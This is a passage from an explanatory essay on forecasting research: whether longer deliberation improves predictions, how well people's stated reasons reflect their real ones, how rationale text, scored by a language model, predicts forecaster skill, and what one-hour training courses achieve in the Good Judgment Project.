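Yoon and colleagues therefore ran three laboratory experiments, with 65, 86 and 100 people. They randomly assigned participants to predict either the results or the scores of 16 to 18 soccer matches. Those who predicted scores again picked fewer correct results. This was true of both experts and novices, although the experts did better overall.

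The researchers varied the question, not how long or hard people thought about it. Someone can guess a score of 2–1 in a second or spend an hour deciding who will win. The study therefore doesn't test Scientific American's conclusion that a quick prediction is likely to beat one that follows deep reflection.

### Separating detail from effort

Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, found further problems with the laboratory experiments. People in the score groups earned money only for an exact score, which is so hard to predict that they may not have bothered to think. They also had to type two numbers, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. Sixteen matches are also far too few to measure small differences in accuracy.

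Kelly ran 19 larger experiments, with nearly 11,000 people and 724 professional games, and later published the work as *When does making detailed predictions make predictions worse?* (2016). In most of the experiments, everyone picked a winner and earned money for correct picks, but some people had to predict the score first. Kelly counted a pick as wise if it matched the betting market's favourite, whether or not that team won, which removes most of the luck from the comparison.

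People who only picked winners chose the favourite 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for people who predicted scores. The difference appeared in 17 of the 19 experiments, so it is probably real, but it is tiny in practice because favourites won only 57.7% of these games. By the formula above, picking favourites 2.5 percentage points more often raises accuracy by about 0.4 points, or one extra correct winner in every 260 games.

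Kelly then tested several explanations. Predicting other details that mattered to the game, such as the number of hits each baseball team would get, did about as much harm as predicting the score. Predicting irrelevant details, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena, did no harm, so tiredness and distraction can't be the cause. People who had predicted scores gave less weight to which team had the better record and which was playing at home, the two most useful cues. Kelly concludes that thinking about details makes them easier to recall, and that people then give them too much weight and better information too little.

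This supports Halberstadt and Levine's first explanation. Kelly's participants were ordinary fans recruited through an advertisement on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and most of them probably had no finely tuned skill to disturb. The second explanation could still be true of real experts. If it is, the harm should grow with skill, but a researcher would need forecasters with track records, rather than people who call themselves experts, to check that.

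In three of the experiments, Kelly also tested whether effort helped by offering 20 or 25 cents for a correct pick in some games and 5 cents in others. People said they thought harder about the games with the larger bonus, but their picks were no better or worse. Those who only picked winners made 70.0% wise picks with the larger bonus and 70.1% with the smaller one.

The extra effort was modest, though. People rated how hard they had thought at an average of 5.80 for the well-paid games and 5.44 for the others. They predicted 31 or 32 games in a survey that took 10 to 20 minutes, so even the people who thought harder spent at most about 40 seconds on each game, which is quick by the standards of political forecasting.

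Kelly also found that people who reported thinking harder than others made wiser picks, even though paying people to think harder had no effect. This matters for the tournament evidence because careful people may be better at picking winners for other reasons, such as knowing more about the sport.

### The claim that distraction helps experts

A bolder claim is that experts forecast best when they don't think consciously about the question. In *Predicting Soccer Matches After Unconscious and Conscious Thought*, Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2009) ran two experiments with 352 and 116 people, who each predicted four or five matches. One group saw the names of the teams and had to answer within 20 seconds. The other two groups saw the names for 20 seconds and answered after a two-minute delay. One of them spent the delay thinking about the matches, and the other did a demanding memory task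 that kept them from thinking consciously about soccer.

The researchers reported that experts in the distracted group made the best predictions. Accuracy rose with expertise in that group but not in the other two. The British Psychological Society, summarizing the work, says the distracted experts seemed to give proper attention to the most important factor, the teams' world rankings. It adds that the researchers warned that unconscious thought isn't always better.

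The researchers split people into a high and a low expertise group based on their self-ratings from 1 to 9, and the result depended on where they drew the line. When critics reanalysed the data using ten other dividing lines, the effect disappeared every time. It was also not statistically significant when the critics used the full range of ratings, or when they measured expertise in the second experiment with a test of knowledge of the world rankings instead of self-ratings.

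Other researchers, including Acker and Newell and colleagues, failed to reproduce the general finding that distraction improves complex decisions, and Kelly notes that a 2015 meta-analysis also challenged it, so it gives Karim little reason to do a crossword before forecasting. The original results didn't support snap judgements either, because experts who answered within 20 seconds did worse than those who had been distracted.

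### Second thoughts about football scores

In these experiments, researchers decided how people would think, but Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019), in *Going with your Gut*, studied people who decided for themselves. They followed 150 players of an online game who each predicted the exact scores of all 380 English Premier League matches in the 2017–18 season, 57,000 forecasts in total. Players could change a forecast until kick-off and could use team news, betting odds or anything else they found.

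The players changed only 6.3% of their forecasts, and the revised scores were right 7.7% of the time, when the original scores would have been right 9.2% of the time. Because this compares two forecasts by the same person for the same match, neither weak players nor difficult matches can explain the difference. The players usually changed their minds soon after making the first forecast, so many of the revisions were probably second thoughts and not responses to news. They also tended to change the number of goals by too much, especially when they raised it.

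Forecasts of exact scores may be unusually easy to make worse by reconsidering them. Even a good guess is right only about one time in ten, and a few low scores are much more common than the rest, so a forecaster who starts with a common score and then imagines how this particular match might go will often switch to a rarer one. Still, being able to look things up and reconsider clearly doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

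### Why the best tournament forecasters spent more time

In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between accuracy and deliberation time, which is how long a person viewed a question before forecasting. This was one of the stronger correlations they found. They treated deliberation time, along with frequent updating, as a sign of engagement. Kokotajlo notes that deliberation time, like intelligence, was useful but was not the dominant factor.

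Elite forecasters also describe working long hours, and some say that the people who win tournaments are the ones who spend the most time. One describes spending half a day on how the US Supreme Court would rule in a free-speech case, building one historical model after another. Few have time to do this for every question, because ten hours on each of 30 questions would take 300 hours. Instead, they tend to spend a spare hour getting a forecast roughly right or updating it when something changes. These are impressions rather than scored comparisons, and forecasters who worked just as long and lost may be less inclined to talk about it.

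The correlation between time and accuracy doesn't prove that thinking longer improves forecasts, because forecasters chose which questions to answer and how long to think. Careful people may both take longer and forecast better. If carefulness had a correlation of about 0.55 with both time and accuracy, it would produce the whole correlation of 0.30 (0.55 × 0.55), even if extra time had no effect on accuracy.

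Some evidence suggests that people who take longer forecast better partly because of the kind of people they are. Mellers and colleagues found that people who took longer over a pattern-recognition test also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.12. Time spent on abstract patterns can't have taught them anything about world politics, so the correlation must reflect something about the people. Similarly, in Kelly's study of basketball and hockey fans, those who said they thought hard did better, but paying people to think harder didn't help. However, the link between time and accuracy in the tournament is stronger than 0.12 and persists after allowing for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from what forecasters did with the time.

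### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

The sports studies and the tournament results are compatible, because the people in them used their time differently. A reader might advise Karim to trust his gut based on the sports studies alone, or to spend the evening on research based on the tournament results alone.

Most of the sports experiments gave people little chance to learn anything new. Participants already knew the teams or saw their records on the screen, so thinking longer could only change how they weighted that information. A tournament forecaster could spend the same time finding out when a parliament would next meet or how often similar governments had fallen. In Satopää and colleagues' model, research can add information, as seeing the second coin flip would, while dwelling on irrelevant details adds noise, as the unrelated coin did.

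The tasks also differed. A basketball team's record contains most of what a fan needs to know, so it is hard to do better than picking the favourite. There is no published record like this for shaky coalitions, and Ruth had to do some work to find her base rate of one in four. If thinking mainly helps people find a base rate, it should help more in politics than in basketball.

The forecasts also took a different form. In most of the sports studies, people only picked a winner, so a fan who was 51% sure and one who was 95% sure gave the same answer. Giving reasons might make people's picks slightly worse but their probabilities more realistic. In a 1980 study, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident when they listed reasons against their own answer. Halberstadt and Levine asked for reasons in favour of a pick, which may be less useful.

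Motivation may also matter. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* argues that the strong incentives of a tournament bring out abilities that laboratory studies of typical performance miss. A volunteer who chooses to spend an hour on a question probably expects to find something useful, whereas a participant required to give three reasons has to produce them even if only one is any good.

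The evidence suggests that more time helps when forecasters use it to find relevant facts or a base rate, and may make forecasts slightly worse when they use it to go over details they already know. Randomised experiments support the finding of harm, but the evidence for the benefit comes mostly from people who chose how much effort to put in.

### The experiment that is missing

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign forecasters with good track records to answer real forecasting questions either immediately or after studying them. Neither the sports experiments nor the tournament did this. The two-response experiments did compare quick and slow answers, but they used puzzles that, unlike forecasting questions, contained all the information needed to solve them.

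A good experiment would separate the effect of thinking from the effect of research. For each question, researchers could randomly assign each forecaster to answer within ten seconds, think for 20 minutes without looking anything up, or do research for 20 minutes. A random half of each group could also write down their reasons before giving a number. Everyone would answer in probabilities, and the researchers would compare Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Each person would forecast each question only once, so that a quick answer couldn't influence a later, slower one.

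If writing down reasons made the ten-second forecasts worse, especially for the people with the best records, that would be good evidence that explaining a forecast interferes with skill. If thinking without research made no difference but research helped, the tournament forecasters probably gained from the facts they found rather than from the thinking.

The experiment would also show whether Karim keeps his lead over Ruth when both have more time. He might be far ahead after ten seconds but level with her after 20 minutes of research, in which case his intuition would mainly save time. If he stayed ahead, he would have some knowledge or skill that Ruth couldn't look up.

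The experiment would need about 450 questions to detect an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score, based on the figures used earlier for two individual forecasters. Having many forecasters answer each question would reduce that number by averaging out their noise, but only up to a point, because a surprising outcome affects the scores of everyone who answered. A forecasting platform that already has hundreds of questions and thousands of scored users could run the experiment at little extra cost.

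## What a forecaster's written reasons reveal about their skill

Ruth gives reasons and Karim gives almost none. Someone choosing between them without seeing their track records could only go by what they said. That would be sensible if the reasons people state are the ones that led to their forecasts. Even if they aren't, it could be sensible if good forecasters tend to write different explanations from bad ones.

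### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people can directly observe little or nothing of how they reach a judgement. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave the stockings' position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

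In another study, sixty students predicted how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. Knowing about that person strongly affected their predictions for some experiments and had no effect on others. Those students said they had relied on the information to the same moderate degree every time.

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, people read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from brief descriptions. For ratings of her intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the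 true effects, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable she was, the readers' reports correlated at −0.31, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They also list influences that people are especially likely to miss. These include things that failed to happen, which rarely come to mind as reasons, and posture or tone of voice, which people have few words for. Karim's cues may include a minister's missing interviews and a prime minister's tired face, so he could struggle to report them. Ruth may find it just as hard to say why she added ten points to her base rate rather than five.

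Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The critics also reanalysed the job applicant study and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects that researchers have confused a decision with its causes. On this view, a shopper may know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position affected the result.

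People's reports of their thinking are also less open to invention when given while they are still working on a problem than when given later, in answer to questions about why they did something. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the first kind of report in a dispute with Nisbett and Wilson, which Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. A forecaster's rationale, the written reasons given with a forecast, is often the second, less reliable kind, because many people type it after settling on a number.

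The best recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed on nine listed features. People then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The stated and actual weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of movies. People also passed Nisbett and Wilson's test by describing their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice.

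About half the people in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. The bigger limitation for Karim's case is that the researchers had already named the nine features. People may be good at saying how much a kitchen mattered when asked about it, yet still fail to mention a cue that nobody had listed. Karim might explain his judgements better if Ruth asked about specific cues instead of asking why.

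Successful forecasters have explanations for their success. One superforecaster credited being good at searching the web and noticing that most people lean towards "yes" when asked whether something interesting will happen. That tendency fits Satopää and colleagues' finding that untrained forecasters expected too much change. But anyone who had read that research could have given the same explanation, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the forecaster understood their own success. The forecaster also claimed to be naturally well calibrated, which describes a skill but doesn't explain it.

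### From counting words to scoring reasoning

A forecaster's written reasons can be partly invented and still reveal something about their skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used 55,099 forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, to compare the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The best wrote more (an average of 69 words and punctuation marks, against 47), used more numbers and less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. A program given only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program's accuracy fell to about 65% when the groups were expanded to 1,000 each, which brought in more people of middling skill.

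Counts of this kind measure reasoning only indirectly. In 2022 Karvetski and other researchers built a program to detect when forecasters compared a question with similar past cases, as Ruth does when she starts from comparable coalitions. They found that this habit was among the features of the text most closely related to a forecaster's accuracy.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, extended the approach to sixty patterns of reasoning. They started with 424,764 rationales from the Good Judgment Project. Many were stock phrases, and "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions.

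The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o each rationale, along with the question and the person's probability. The model scored every pattern 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers then combined the scores using a form of regression that drops patterns that add little. They fitted the regression on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every fifth.

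The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. Older text-analysis methods, including the 2022 program, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39 on the same data.

GPT-4o might have given lower scores to the reasoning of people who were wrong because its training data included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same scoring, without refitting it, to a newer study whose questions closed in summer 2025, after the training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so knowledge of the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

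### Why the text says more about forecasters than about forecasts

A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will get a Brier score of 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the tenth time. Nobody can predict from the rationale which score the forecaster will get. Over many forecasts the luck averages out, and the quality of the reasoning becomes easier to see.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a sense of how much difference this makes. Suppose a text score has a correlation of 0.6 with a person's underlying skill. Its correlation with their average result on n questions is then

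0.6 × √rₙ

where rₙ is the reliability of a record of n questions. The forecasters who worked alone had a reliability of about 0.05 for one question, which gives a correlation of 0.13. For 50 questions the reliability is about 0.72 and the correlation is 0.51. The same text score looks feeble in one comparison and strong in the other.

In Karvetski and colleagues' data, a forecaster's past accuracy was also much more strongly correlated with their accuracy in the next season (0.70 on average) than with the accuracy of their single forecasts (0.13).

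The researchers also measured accuracy differently for single forecasts and for forecasters. They compared a single forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the 11 previous forecasts by other people. They scored forecasters over the whole life of each question, which also rewards updating.

### The patterns in good and bad rationales

The table shows the weights of some patterns in the combined scores. A positive weight means the pattern was associated with better accuracy after accounting for the other patterns. The two columns use different measures of accuracy, so the weights are comparable only within a column.

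| Pattern in the rationale | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The probability matches the words | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Considers the time left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Agrees with a teammate | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Uses base rates or other statistics | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Appeals to gut feeling without evidence | −0.001 | 0 |
| Looks only for supporting evidence | −0.010 | −0.017 |
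| Expresses extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Ignores past cases | 0 | −0.027 |
| The probability contradicts the words | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |

The pattern with the largest positive weight is consistency between a forecaster's written reasons and the probability they give. If someone writes that an event is very unlikely and then gives it 40%, a reader can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the subject. Good forecasters also tended to be concrete and factual, while bad ones relied more on generalities.

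Using base rates was associated with better accuracy when considered separately, but it has almost no weight of its own because its value overlaps with that of other patterns, such as the penalty for ignoring past cases. Base rates were also fairly rare. The model detected statistical reasoning in 19% of rationales and causal reasoning in 77%.

Some of the weights may have little to do with reasoning. For example, only forecasters on teams could agree with teammates, and working in a team itself made forecasters more accurate.

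Before scoring the rationales, the researchers predicted whether each pattern would be associated with better or worse accuracy. Of the 36 patterns most clearly related to accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction. One exception was complaining that the situation was too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy.

Zong and colleagues found that the best forecasters made more uncertain statements, but Karvetski and colleagues found that speculation with words like "could" and "might" was associated with worse forecasts. A likely explanation for the difference is that a forecaster who writes "it seems unlikely" is judging a probability, while one who writes "the army might step in" is only naming a possibility. Thinking of many such possibilities can distort a forecast, as it did when Hickman listed ways Xi Jinping might lose his post.

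### What the result on gut feeling means

Rationales that appealed to gut feeling tended to go with worse forecasts and worse forecasters. The model flagged instinctive reasoning "without citing evidence or data", in phrases such as "I feel" or "I sense". The missing evidence may therefore entirely explain the worse results, so they don't necessarily count against Karim. When the calculation includes the other patterns, gut feeling has almost no weight.

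The model also couldn't detect intuition that a forecaster didn't mention. If Karim thought of 60% at a glance and then wrote two sentences about the lost coalition partner and the coming budget vote, the model would score his reasons as factual and concrete. Another forecaster might research for an hour and then type "just a feeling, but I think he survives this". The score describes what people wrote, and some of those who wrote about feelings had probably put in little effort.

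The study left out explanations shorter than ten words, so it would have excluded Karim's actual one, "The prime minister looks finished," which has five. It therefore can't show how accurate forecasters are when they give a number and almost no reasons.

### Text exposes weak forecasters better than it finds strong ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by their combined text score. Average accuracy, measured as the difference in Brier score from the recent crowd, improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third-lowest. It improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three. A very poor rationale was therefore a useful sign of a less accurate forecast, but forecasts with excellent rationales were hardly more accurate than those with ordinary ones.

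The pattern was similar but less extreme for individual forecasters. Their accuracy improved by 0.24 standard deviations across the bottom three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

One reason may be that bad forecasts often contain visible mistakes that good ones mostly lack. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), an essay by members of the forecasting company FutureSearch, similarly says that elite forecasters "make far fewer big mistakes". Two rationales without big mistakes can look much alike, even if one author has a better sense of which facts matter.

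This also limits how much the text score can improve a crowd forecast. The researchers took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only those with the best rationales. The median of these was hardly more accurate than the median of all 30, because most extreme forecasts already have little effect on a median. Choosing people by their past accuracy, or by the average text score of all their rationales, helped more.

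### Track records and human readers

Past accuracy was the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy in the following season, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for the size of a person's revisions, 0.55 for the text score and 0.30 for the length of their rationales. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, so part of the 0.70 may arise because people who answered many questions in one season also did so in the next.

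For single forecasts, the text score did slightly better than past accuracy, at 0.16 against 0.13. A rationale may show that a good forecaster was careless on a particular forecast, which past accuracy can't show.

Human readers judged rationales less well than the language model did. In the project's last season, forecasters on a separate platform rated 5,190 rationales from 1 to 5 for how useful they were and how well they followed the project's checklist of good practice. The average rating correlated with the accuracy of the forecast at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the model saw the forecaster's probability. The human raters couldn't notice when the probability contradicted the rationale, which was one of the most useful signs.

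The raters also favoured longer rationales. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, but length had practically no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. They almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign in the text. They also didn't agree much with each other, as the average correlation between two raters' scores for the same rationales was 0.33.

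People did better in the newer study, where they rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecast. Their ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the model's 0.16. A rationale's length still predicted its rating better than any of the sixty patterns did, so people may trust one colleague's forecast over another's partly because that colleague talked for longer in a meeting.

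### Whether the unexplained part is tacit skill

By a rough estimate, the text score misses about 57% of the variation in forecasters' lasting skill. A correlation of 0.70 between seasons suggests that about 70% of the variation in a season's results comes from lasting differences between people. Even a perfect measure of those differences would therefore correlate only √0.70, or about 0.84, with a season's results. The text score's correlation with results was 0.55, which implies a correlation of 0.55/0.84, or about 0.66, with the lasting differences. Squaring that gives the share of their variation that the score accounts for, about 43%.

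The text score therefore misses more than half of the lasting differences between forecasters, even after allowing for luck. Tacit skill is one possible explanation. Karvetski and colleagues say that forecasters may leave out reasoning because it is tacit or hard to put into words, but also because they are short of time. They add that forecasters may include justifications that had nothing to do with their forecast.

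The median rationale was 35 words long. A forecaster who spent an evening reading about coalition law might sum up what they learned in two sentences and leave out the rest, even though they could easily have written it down.

The scoring was also crude. None of the sixty patterns measures whether the facts in a rationale are true or relevant. If Ruth cites a lost budget vote and a weaker forecaster cites an irrelevant opinion poll, both can score as factual and concrete, even though anyone reading the two rationales could see that Ruth chose better evidence. When the researchers had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the same rationales, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.65. Combining the patterns more flexibly raised the correlation with single forecasts from 0.19 to 0.22, so the original method had left some information unused.

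Effort after the first forecast accounts for more of the gap. People who keep updating do better on the season-long measure, and the number of forecasts a person made per question correlated at 0.52 with their accuracy. But the text came only from the first rationale on each question, which can't show whether its author will keep checking the news for the next three months.

A stricter test would compare the first forecasts of people with similar text scores, research time and updating habits. If some of them stayed ahead season after season, and other capable people couldn't match them even with the leaders' full notes, their advantage would be a good candidate for tacit skill. Until someone runs such a test, the unexplained half is only an upper limit on how much of the skill is tacit, and the true share is probably smaller.

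### How much weight an unexplained number deserves

A listener can use Karim's track record without knowing how he thinks. The main adjustment is for luck. If reliability is rₙ, the best estimate of his true lead over Ruth is rₙ times his lead so far, provided the listener had no earlier reason to favour either of them. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.02 in Brier score, based on the earlier rule for weighting two forecasts and an assumed typical disagreement of 25 points between Ruth and Karim.

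| Questions they have both answered | Estimated true lead | Karim's weight | Combined forecast for the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 15 | 0.009 | 57% | 49% |
| 200 | 0.018 | 65% | 51% |

The record changes the combined forecast by only about four points. Ignoring Karim because he can't explain his reasoning would change it by 16 points, from 51% to Ruth's 35%.

A set of written rationales can tell a listener something about a forecaster's skill when there is no track record. A text score that has a correlation of 0.66 with lasting skill is about as informative as a record of 15 scored questions, which has the same correlation (√0.44). This comparison is rough because it combines results from two groups of forecasters and applies to an average over at least five rationales. But a manager could have those rationales on the first day, whereas 15 outcomes might take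 months.

A forecaster's failure to give reasons seems to be weak evidence of low skill at most. Forecasters who wrote at least ten usable rationales in a season were only 0.13 standard deviations more accurate than the average of everyone who answered the same questions, including people who wrote nothing. The language model's results suggest that an explanation that contradicts the forecast is more worrying than a missing one.

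The FutureSearch essay argues that accuracy is the wrong focus because forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, and that forecasting platforms discard most of this value. For example, when 50 superforecasters studied the origins of Covid-19, the published summary reported that they had used base rates and scientific evidence but didn't specify either, so a reader who disagreed with the forecast had nothing to examine. FutureSearch builds a forecasting system that supplies reasons, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but its complaint about the summary is fair.

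Tournaments add to the problem because they reward numerical forecasts. Another essay, *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, points out that forecasters competing for rank have an incentive to keep good evidence and methods to themselves. In Collins's terms, this is concealed knowledge, which an outsider could easily mistake for knowledge that nobody can express. Some platforms try to counter this by giving badges for rationales.

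Readers can check a forecaster's score even though they often can't check the reasons behind a forecast. People plan their day around weather forecasts without seeing the model behind them, because the forecasts have a good record. Reasons also take time to write, and the ratings in the Good Judgment Project suggest that readers would reward long ones whether or not they were accurate.

That reply works only where enough questions have been resolved. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a series of disasters that really have a 1% chance. After 300 independent questions, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the disasters will have happened (0.99³⁰⁰), so a record with no disasters would barely count against the 1% figure. For rare or distant events, a listener has to rely much more on the forecaster's reasons.

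Reasons are also useful when forecasters have good records, because they show whether two forecasts depend on the same evidence. Suppose a listener starts at 50%, and two reliable people each say 70%. If both have read the same newspaper report, the listener should settle on 70%. If their evidence is separate, the listener should multiply their odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. For this purpose, Karim only needs to say whether he has heard anything that Ruth hasn't, and doesn't need to defend his 60%.

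## What written rules and short courses can teach

Ruth can't learn much from a five-word explanation, but she might learn more from people who have studied many forecasters and written down what the good ones do.

Each year, researchers at the Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen forecasters a course that took less than an hour, then compared their scores with those of untrained forecasters. Later versions of the course included quizzes to check understanding. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of all four years. The experiment is a fairly direct test of whether people can learn forecasting skill by reading about it.

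### The ten guidelines

In the first year, the researchers tried two courses. One taught scenario thinking, much as US intelligence agencies already did. Forecasters learned to question their assumptions, imagine the best and worst cases, and avoid predicting too much change. The other taught reasoning with probabilities. The researchers merged the two in the second year. For the third, they drew on what they had seen the best forecasters do and produced ten guidelines whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW. Ruth could apply them to the coalition like this:

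- *Comparison classes.* She starts from how often similar coalitions have fallen within six months.
- *Hunt for the right information.* She finds out when parliament sits, whether a budget vote is due before July, and what exactly counts as the government falling.
- *Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate.* She revises her number when a minister resigns, and also when a month passes quietly.
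- *Mathematical and statistical models.* She looks for a published model of how long governments last.
- *Post-mortem analysis.* In July she works out why her forecast was good or bad.
- *Select the right questions to answer.* She skips questions on which she has no advantage. In the fourth year, the researchers changed this to choosing how much effort each question deserves.
- *Know the power players and their preferences.* The remaining junior partner may dislike the prime minister but fear an early election even more.
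- *Norms and protocols of institutions.* In some countries, parliament can remove a prime minister only by agreeing on a successor.
- *Other perspectives should inform forecasts.* She reads what the opposition and foreign observers expect.
- *Wildcards, accidents, and black swans.* She leaves some probability for a death or a scandal that nobody foresees.

Ruth can turn some of these into arithmetic. Suppose she finds that 25% of similar coalitions fell within six months, as did 40% of coalitions that had just lost a partner and 16% of this country's past governments. The trainees also learned to average several estimates, which here gives 27%. If the government is still standing at the end of March, three of the six months remain. A steady risk of 27% over six months is 1 − √0.73, or about 15%, over three. Ruth should therefore lower her forecast from 27% to about 15%, even if nothing has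 happened.

Other guidelines leave almost all the judgement to the forecaster. She may know that the junior coalition partner's preferences matter and still have no idea whether it will leave the government. She could recite all ten guidelines and still forecast badly, just as Ryle's chess player could recite the maxims of chess and still play badly.

Even choosing a comparison class takes judgement. Chang and colleagues give the example of the US claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. About 13% had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons of some kind, and in the Middle East the figure was about 17%. The guideline doesn't settle which figure to use, but even a vague guideline can prevent a very large mistake. Policymakers treated the claim as practically certain, and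 any of the three figures should have made the analysts pause.

### Four years of results

The table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale for people who worked alone.

| Year and course | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
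| 4, CHAMPS KNOW revised | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 6 to 11%, but its results section gives 12% for the second year. The difference between trained and untrained forecasters was statistically significant every year. The gains were smaller after the researchers added the political guidelines, but the volunteers had also changed, because people from rival teams joined in the third year.

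Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. In the first year, 152 untrained forecasters did so, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the less committed trainees had dropped out, the training would look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of the first two years and also found a clear benefit from training.

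An hour of training improved accuracy by about 10%, which is a large gain for so little time. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that it is as large as the gain from an extra 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Ability and practice also improved accuracy, separately from training. People who scored higher on a combination of numeracy, reflection and pattern tests forecast better in all four years. They gained slightly less from the scenario course in the first year, but after that training helped people of different abilities about equally. Grit and open-mindedness made no consistent difference.

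Chang and colleagues measured practice by the number of forecasts a person made per question, and people who made more were more accurate. This measure is imperfect because revising a forecast lets people use the latest news, whether or not they become more skilled. A previous year in the tournament did not by itself make people more accurate. Training, ability, motivation and updating together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

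### Which guidelines went with accuracy

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which guidelines they had used in explaining a forecast. The table shows how often they ticked each guideline and the average score of the forecasts they ticked it for. Lower scores are better.

| Guideline | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
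| Select the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten guidelines together, only using comparison classes was clearly linked to better accuracy. Holding post-mortems and considering other perspectives were linked to worse accuracy. The researchers point out that people usually hold a post-mortem after a bad forecast, so this link is no reason to stop holding them. As a group, the political guidelines were not related to accuracy.

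These results can't show which guidelines work, because forecasters chose when to use them. Careful people may be more likely to look for a comparison class, or to say that they did. The analysis also treats every explanation as independent, although one person may have written dozens, so it overstates how certain the differences are. Forecasts whose explanations had no box ticked were slightly more accurate than the rest, so ticking a box was not a general sign of accuracy. To measure each guideline's effect, researchers would have to teach different guidelines to different people, as Chang and colleagues recommend.

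The trained forecasters had all learned to start from a base rate, but they cited comparison classes in only 9% of their 6,714 explanations. They cited searching for information in 45%. Some of the gap between trained novices and the best forecasters may therefore come from people not using rules they know.

### Better judgement or more effort

The forum page *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* raises the worry that training might work by making people take the task more seriously. Trained forecasters did return to their questions more often, making 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.35 for untrained people, and 4.27 compared with 1.90 in the third.

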